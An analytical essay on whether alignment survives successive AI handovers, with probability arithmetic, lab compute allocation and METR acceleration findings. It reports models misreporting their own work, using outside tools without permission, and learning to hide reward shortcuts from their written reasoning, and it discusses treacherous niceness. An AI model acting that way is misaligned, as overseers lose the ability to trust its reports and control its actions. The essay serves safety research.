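A 5% risk of failure at each handover adds up to a 40% chance that something goes wrong over ten handovers, and so a 60% chance that all ten succeed. At the 98% success rate used as an example in the forum exchange, the chance that all ten succeed would be 82%. To raise it to 90%, each handover would have to succeed about 99% of the time. These figures assume that the first AI was aligned. If there were only an 80% chance of that, the 60% would fall to 48%.

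The formula assigns the same risk to every handover, which neither side of the argument believes. In Greenblatt's basin, each generation is better than the last at aligning the next, so the risk should fall. The critic expects each level of capability to bring a new kind of problem, in which case the risk could rise.

| Chance of failure at each handover | Chance that alignment survives all ten |
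|---|---|
| 5% every time | 0.60 |
| 5% at first, then half as much each time | 0.90 |
| 5% at first, then one percentage point more each time | 0.37 |

If the risk halves with each handover, the first handover accounts for about half of the total risk, so people should concentrate on getting it right while they can still check the work. If the risk keeps rising, a perfect first handover would raise the overall chance of success only from 37% to 39%, so it would be better to make fewer handovers.

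The formula also assumes that nobody repairs failures, but an aligned assistant that finds a fault in its successor before release can try again. If assistants fixed half of the failures in the first row, the risk at each step would fall to 2.5% and the total chance of success would rise from 60% to 78%. However, once a misaligned system has taken over the checking, it has no reason to repair itself.

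### Why one change of architecture may be riskier than many small steps

After several successful handovers, people would have some evidence that the next would succeed. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple rule for such cases. If something has worked n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it works next time is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten successes, the rule gives 11/12, or about 92%. But it applies only if the next attempt is of the same kind as the earlier ones. The first handover from a language model to a brain-like AGI has no earlier attempts of its kind, so the rule gives one half. I wouldn't use that as a forecast, since people would know a good deal about the new system. But the drop from 92% shows how much of the confidence came from assuming the next case would be like the earlier ten.

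Byrnes gives a reason why the earlier successes might not count. He divides the behaviour of a newly trained language model into genuine niceness, niceness that turns into betrayal when an opportunity arises, and everything else, such as grumpy or incoherent replies. Training on people's approval removes most of these other replies. It can't separate genuine niceness from the treacherous kind, because the two look the same to the people giving approval. The finished model is mostly trustworthy only because genuine niceness was much more common than the treacherous kind in the human text it was first trained on.

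Ten generations of language models could all benefit from the genuine niceness they pick up by imitating human text. Their developers might credit the approval training, even though the ten successes would be stronger evidence about human writing than about the training. A brain-like AGI doesn't imitate human text, so it wouldn't start with that niceness. The same training might then produce a system that was nice only until it had a better option.

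A brain-like system would also make any later handover more dangerous. Because it keeps learning, its reward function can correct many of its mistakes afterwards. Byrnes points out that correction comes too late for irreversible actions, such as creating a new AGI. If the brain-like system took over the safety work and designed the next system badly, a lower reward afterwards wouldn't undo the mistake.

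Suppose alignment must survive nine small handovers that each succeed 99% of the time and one change of architecture that succeeds 60% of the time. The chance that it survives them all is 55%. Raising the success rate of each small handover to 99.9% increases that chance only to 59%, while raising the success rate of the architecture change to 80% instead increases it to 73%. On these made-up numbers, assistants should spend most of their effort on the change of architecture, although they would have most experience with the small handovers.

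Developers might be able to split the large step into smaller ones. If early versions of the successor still rely partly on imitation, as Greenblatt expects, developers could reduce that reliance gradually and test each version before going further. This would work best if trustworthiness also declined gradually. If it disappeared suddenly once imitation no longer explained most of the system's behavior, the early tests would give little warning. A conspicuous change of architecture might at least make people more careful than they would be with another routine upgrade.

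### How trustworthy assistants are now

The assistants of late 2026 show some of the faults that would matter most in a handoff. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

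Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to scrap the model's release in an interview with the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but worse in two respects. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

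People can work with an assistant like that if they check its claims against a record of its actions, but after a handoff they would be relying on its own account. The case also shows that alignment can get worse from one generation to the next even when the company and the general type of AI stay the same. OpenAI's tests caught the problem, and people were able to repair this failed step because they were still making the decision.

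Google looks for similar faults in its own models. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe Google's approach to safety and security for its October model, and the company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model for cheating, overreach and specification gaming (satisfying the literal wording of a task but not its purpose). Good results on such tests would show only that a model behaves well in the situations tested, which is a small part of what Greenblatt's conditions require.

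Google also describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. The shortcuts it discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the training had partly taught the model not to mention its shortcuts. Google's staff noticed because they also measured the unmentioned ones. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. An assistant in charge of training a successor could make the same mistake with good intentions, and would see the same apparent improvement.

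None of this amounts to a handoff yet. Google finds in its safety report that AI is automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but hasn't significantly accelerated the research as a whole. Companies therefore still have time to test how assistants behave with more responsibility. For example, they could have assistants recommend whether to release each new model, without showing them the staff's decision, and record how often the two agree. An assistant that had recommended releasing GPT-6.1 Astra would not be ready to decide when to switch on a brain-like AGI.

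## Would the assistants be put to work on the successor's safety?

An assistant could pass every test of that kind and still do nothing for the successor's safety, because it works on whatever its users assign, and Byrnes expects them to assign other work.

### Byrnes's argument from neglect

His reason is that people can already work on the safety of reinforcement learners, but few choose to. He guesses that perhaps 1,000 times as much money and effort goes into making reinforcement learners more powerful as into making them safe. He sees no reason for this to change when language models do the research.

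An example with made-up numbers shows why the division of labor between building the successor and making it safe matters. Suppose building it takes 50,000 person-years of work and making it safe takes 100, and each year people put 5,000 person-years into building and 5 into safety. The successor arrives in ten years, and the safety work is ready in twenty. If assistants make everybody ten times as productive, the successor takes one year and the safety work takes two, so the safety work is still late. But if people moved just 5 of the 5,000 person-years to safety each year, both would finish at almost the same time.

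Whether assistants would change the proportions depends on why they are so lopsided. Researchers choose subjects that they enjoy and can build a career on, but an assistant has no career to protect. An employer who wanted a decade of work on compassion in reinforcement learners might struggle to hire anyone for it, yet could start a thousand assistants on it tomorrow. Assistants could therefore end the neglect if it comes mainly from researchers' preferences, but cheap labour won't help much if it comes from funders who want products.

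### Easier to score, easier to automate

Even a company that wanted to treat alignment and capabilities research equally might find that assistants were better at capabilities research. A reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that people can ultimately check capabilities research by whether it earns money, but must rely on their own fallible judgement to assess alignment research. Developers can also recover from a failed attempt at a more capable AI, but perhaps not from a failed attempt at an aligned one. The reader concluded that capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment research. If so, the least worried developers will press ahead, and only laws or social pressure could hold them back. Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible.

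Recent tests are consistent with this. METR rates a model by how long the tasks it can complete would take people, and found that this length was doubling every four months. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are more like research on an unbuilt successor than programming is.

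Some capabilities research is also hard to score. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where reinforcement learning is difficult to apply, and finding a new paradigm requires choosing a new direction. So this advantage may be larger for improving today's models than for discovering their replacements.

Companies also have commercial reasons to improve their assistants' judgement. Another reader of Carlsmith's essay described looking up how long cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers after releasing them, and finding two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10. The figures differed because one experiment rested on a false assumption about what it measured, so repeating both experiments would only have produced the same figures again. Spotting such an error takes judgement, which any company that sells AI to biologists will want its models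 to have.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best public evidence on how much AI has sped up capabilities research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

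The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The size of the effect surprised some experts. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

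Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central conclusion.

A different gap matters more for the bridge argument. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. A company's own account may not be a good substitute for that check. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

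Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves must be going. Capabilities grow through better software and through more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate c, and software used to improve at rate s, doubling the total requires software to improve faster by a factor of

2 + c / s

This is 3 if software and compute used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if software contributed twice as much. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if that matters as much as labour, research output rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase 4 to 9 times. Since faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she settles on about 10, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

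The same square root applies to a safety team. Assistants that gave it ten times the labour, with no extra chips, would make its research about 3.2 times as fast. With four times the chips as well, its research would be 6.3 times as fast. If the company instead moved half the team's chips to capabilities research, the team would be only 2.2 times as fast, even with ten times the labour. Plentiful assistants therefore don't make up for a company's unwillingness to share its chips.

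### How much laboratories give to safety

Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work took about 6% of its R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July and AI-driven research took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies disclose how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate compute. Anthropic also promises there to let outside evaluators verify its own figures.

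At 6%, safety work gets one chip for every sixteen that go to other research, far more than Byrnes's estimate of one in a thousand. But that estimate concerns reinforcement learners, while the 6% covers all safety work. If a hundredth of the 6% went to the safety of a brain-like successor, that would be about 1/1,700 of the company's R&D compute. There is no public figure for the real share.

Counting publications doesn't settle the question either. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify the companies' published research. Readers objected that the count missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and that companies don't publish most of their work on language-model capabilities.

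Companies spend heavily on safety when the danger comes from systems they already run. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that in August OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to its compute costs. Companies have much less reason to spend on the safety of a brain-like successor, since it doesn't exist and a competitor may be the one to build it.

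*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies commit in advance to devoting a quarter of all their compute to safety once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the public counterpart of Anthropic's measure. The post puts GPT-6 Astra at 169. If language models reached 205 before brain-like AI did, the commitment would take effect while they were still in use, and some of that compute could go to preparing for a successor. But a brain-like AI that looked unimpressive until late, as Byrnes expects, wouldn't trigger the commitment until little time was left.

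An economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) supports committing compute to safety early. In the model, a laboratory divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Taking extra safety compute from customers, mostly early on, reduces a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but another result applies well to the successor. Committing a fixed share of compute to safety before anyone knows which methods will work has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capabilities.

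Outsiders would need a way to check such promises, especially since OpenAI reportedly never delivered the 20% it promised its Superalignment team. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log the purpose and hours of every job on their chips and publish the totals. They argue that the basic version is too easy to cheat, but stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to mislead. That error would matter little for a promise of 25%, but it would be far larger than any share companies are likely to give to brain-like AI, so auditors would have to inspect that work separately.

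### New hires and cheap outside labour

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, disputes the common claim that every company plans to have AI do its alignment research for it. He thinks of AIs that do research much as he thinks of new hires. There is a lot of work to do, and he wants the most competent help he can get, even if it is better than he is. A new hire might be disruptive, or might produce work that only looks good because the manager can't judge it, and he thinks these risks are worse with AI. But nobody would describe hiring people to do the work as his safety plan. If he has a plan, he says, it might be to repeatedly forecast capabilities and risks and work out how to address them.

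A critic responded with an analogy in which a charity hires ten thousand copies of one very fast worker and puts some of them in its personnel department. If the copies turn out badly, they will recruit more like themselves. Shah replied that people also mislead and flatter their managers, and that he would be far more optimistic if these were the only problems.

Like new hires, the assistants would mostly do what the organisation already does. A laboratory that gives 6% of its research compute to safety, nearly all of it for language models, won't change that allocation by adding a million assistants. Shah's plan would cover a brain-like successor only if his team's forecasts included one.

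Even people eager to automate alignment have plenty of work for assistants to do on current systems. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), by a working alignment researcher, rejects the idea that current alignment is good enough for AI to take over from here. It calls for ways to use more compute to improve honesty, monitoring, obedience to users' intentions and the alignment of large groups of agents. This work would make assistants more trustworthy without requiring anyone to study their successor.

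The neglected work may be more likely to get done outside the laboratories. The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment cost $22 an hour, so a grant of $1 million would buy about 45,000 hours, or more than 22 years of full-time work. Few people study the safety of brain-like AI, so one philanthropist could multiply the hours spent on it without persuading any company to change its priorities. Many experiments on small learners would also need little computing power.

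Outsiders would have worse tools, though. Mowshowitz quotes a forecaster who thinks companies have stronger models than the public does and run them with about 10,000 times more compute. Someone who understands brain-like AI would also have to decide what to study with those 45,000 hours, and such people are scarce. Byrnes's point about neglect therefore applies strongly to companies but less to outsiders, for whom a shortage of people may matter more than a shortage of money.

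### Advancing the safer kind of AI

If companies will neglect the successor's safety anyway, a researcher might try to keep it from arriving first. A forum post from 2026 argues that people who think language models are unusually easy to align may have good reason to make them more capable, so that superintelligence comes from language models and not from something more dangerous. Let q be the chance that language models get there first, and let d and D be the chances of disaster with language models and with the other kind. The overall chance of disaster is

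q × d + (1 − q) × D

The post imagines a genius who can shift any one of these numbers by a tenth. Working on the safety of language models then lowers the overall chance by 1 percentage point, making them more capable lowers it by nearly 4, and working on the safety of the other kind lowers it by nearly 5. The values q = 50%, d = 20% and D = 95% give these results:

| What the genius changes | From | To | Overall chance of disaster |
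|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | | 57.5% |
| Danger from language models | 20% | 18% | 56.5% |
| Chance that language models get there first | 50% | 55% | 53.75% |
| Danger from the other kind | 95% | 85.5% | 52.75% |

The post calls the equal shifts arbitrary. Many people are already trying to make language models superintelligent, so one more may make little difference, but making brain-like AI safe might be so hard that any effort is wasted. Suppose 5,000 people work on language-model capabilities and 20 on the safety of brain-like AI. A newcomer adds 0.02% to the larger group's effort or 5% to the smaller group's. Even if effort on brain-like safety were fifty times less effective, the newcomer would lower the chance of disaster about six times as much by joining the smaller group. These head counts are made up, but the real ones probably also favour joining the smaller group.

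The calculation also assumes that aligning language models helps only if they reach superintelligence first, so it leaves out any help that aligned assistants could give in making brain-like AI safe. If the same work produced assistants that lowered the danger from brain-like AI by a relative 2%, from 95% to about 93%, its benefit would nearly double. If they lowered the danger by a relative 8%, aligning language models would do as much good as the genius's direct work on brain-like AI.

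The argument for capabilities work has a more serious problem. More capable language models may not raise q, since they could help somebody discover brain-like AI. If they lowered q from 50% to 45%, the chance of disaster would rise to 61.25%. Faster progress also leaves less time for safety research of every kind. If the lost time added about 4 percentage points to the chance of disaster in both cases, it would cancel the gain from raising q to 55%.

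### How better assistants could hasten the successor

Alignment researchers face a milder form of the same problem, because more reliable assistants also help the people looking for a successor. METR's doubling shows that AI can speed up AI research substantially. It doesn't show that assistants are already helping the search for a successor, because it concerns language models at a company that builds them. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year, and Cotra warns that if it compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

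Whether better assistants leave researchers more prepared for the successor depends partly on how people use them. Suppose the successor would otherwise arrive in ten years, after ten years' worth of preparation. If better assistants double the pace of preparation but bring the successor forward to year six, researchers finish twelve years' worth. If the successor arrives in year four instead, they finish only eight. If it arrives in year six but nobody assigns the assistants to preparation, researchers finish only six years' worth, less than they would have without better assistants.

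Researchers can reduce this downside by choosing improvements that matter less to people building a successor, such as getting assistants to admit when their evidence about an unfamiliar system is weak, or finding better ways to detect scheming. Such work helps safety research more than capabilities research, although nobody can completely separate the two.

### What researchers could do now

Researchers who take the successor seriously can align language models, study brain-like AGI directly, or prepare materials that assistants could use to study it later. Those materials would include precise problem statements, test environments and small learners with known goals. The value of each kind of work depends on what happens to language models.

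| Work done now | Language models aren't displaced | The successor comes soon | The successor comes after years of good assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning language models | Directly useful | Helps mainly with oversight and early warnings | Makes the assistants' research trustworthy |
| Studying brain-like AGI directly | Useful mainly if reinforcement learning comes to dominate language models | Supplies most of what people will know | Gives assistants ideas to criticise and extend |
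| Preparing materials for assistants | Some tests apply to language models too | People can run the tests themselves | Lets assistants start at once |

Aligning language models has value in every column, but far more people already work on it than on either of the other two options. A researcher who could do any of the three would probably add more by studying brain-like AGI or preparing materials for assistants. Of those two, studying brain-like AGI is the better choice for someone who expects it within a few years, or who has original ideas about it, because assistants are weakest at producing such ideas.

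Many more people could prepare materials, including those who know reinforcement learning but have no theory of the brain. This work also uses human labour where assistants most need help, in deciding what to measure. A good set of materials on honesty might contain several small learners, a hundred situations in which a false report would benefit the learner, and a second set of situations that the assistants never see.

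Such materials would also reduce the neglect that worries Byrnes. A company with spare chips for a weekend is unlikely to invent a research programme on brain-like AI, but it might run one that was ready to use. A philanthropist could fund the work without first finding one of the few experts to direct all of it. A badly chosen score could set the assistants working towards the wrong goal, so the experts should spend their time looking for flaws in the tests before anyone runs them at scale.
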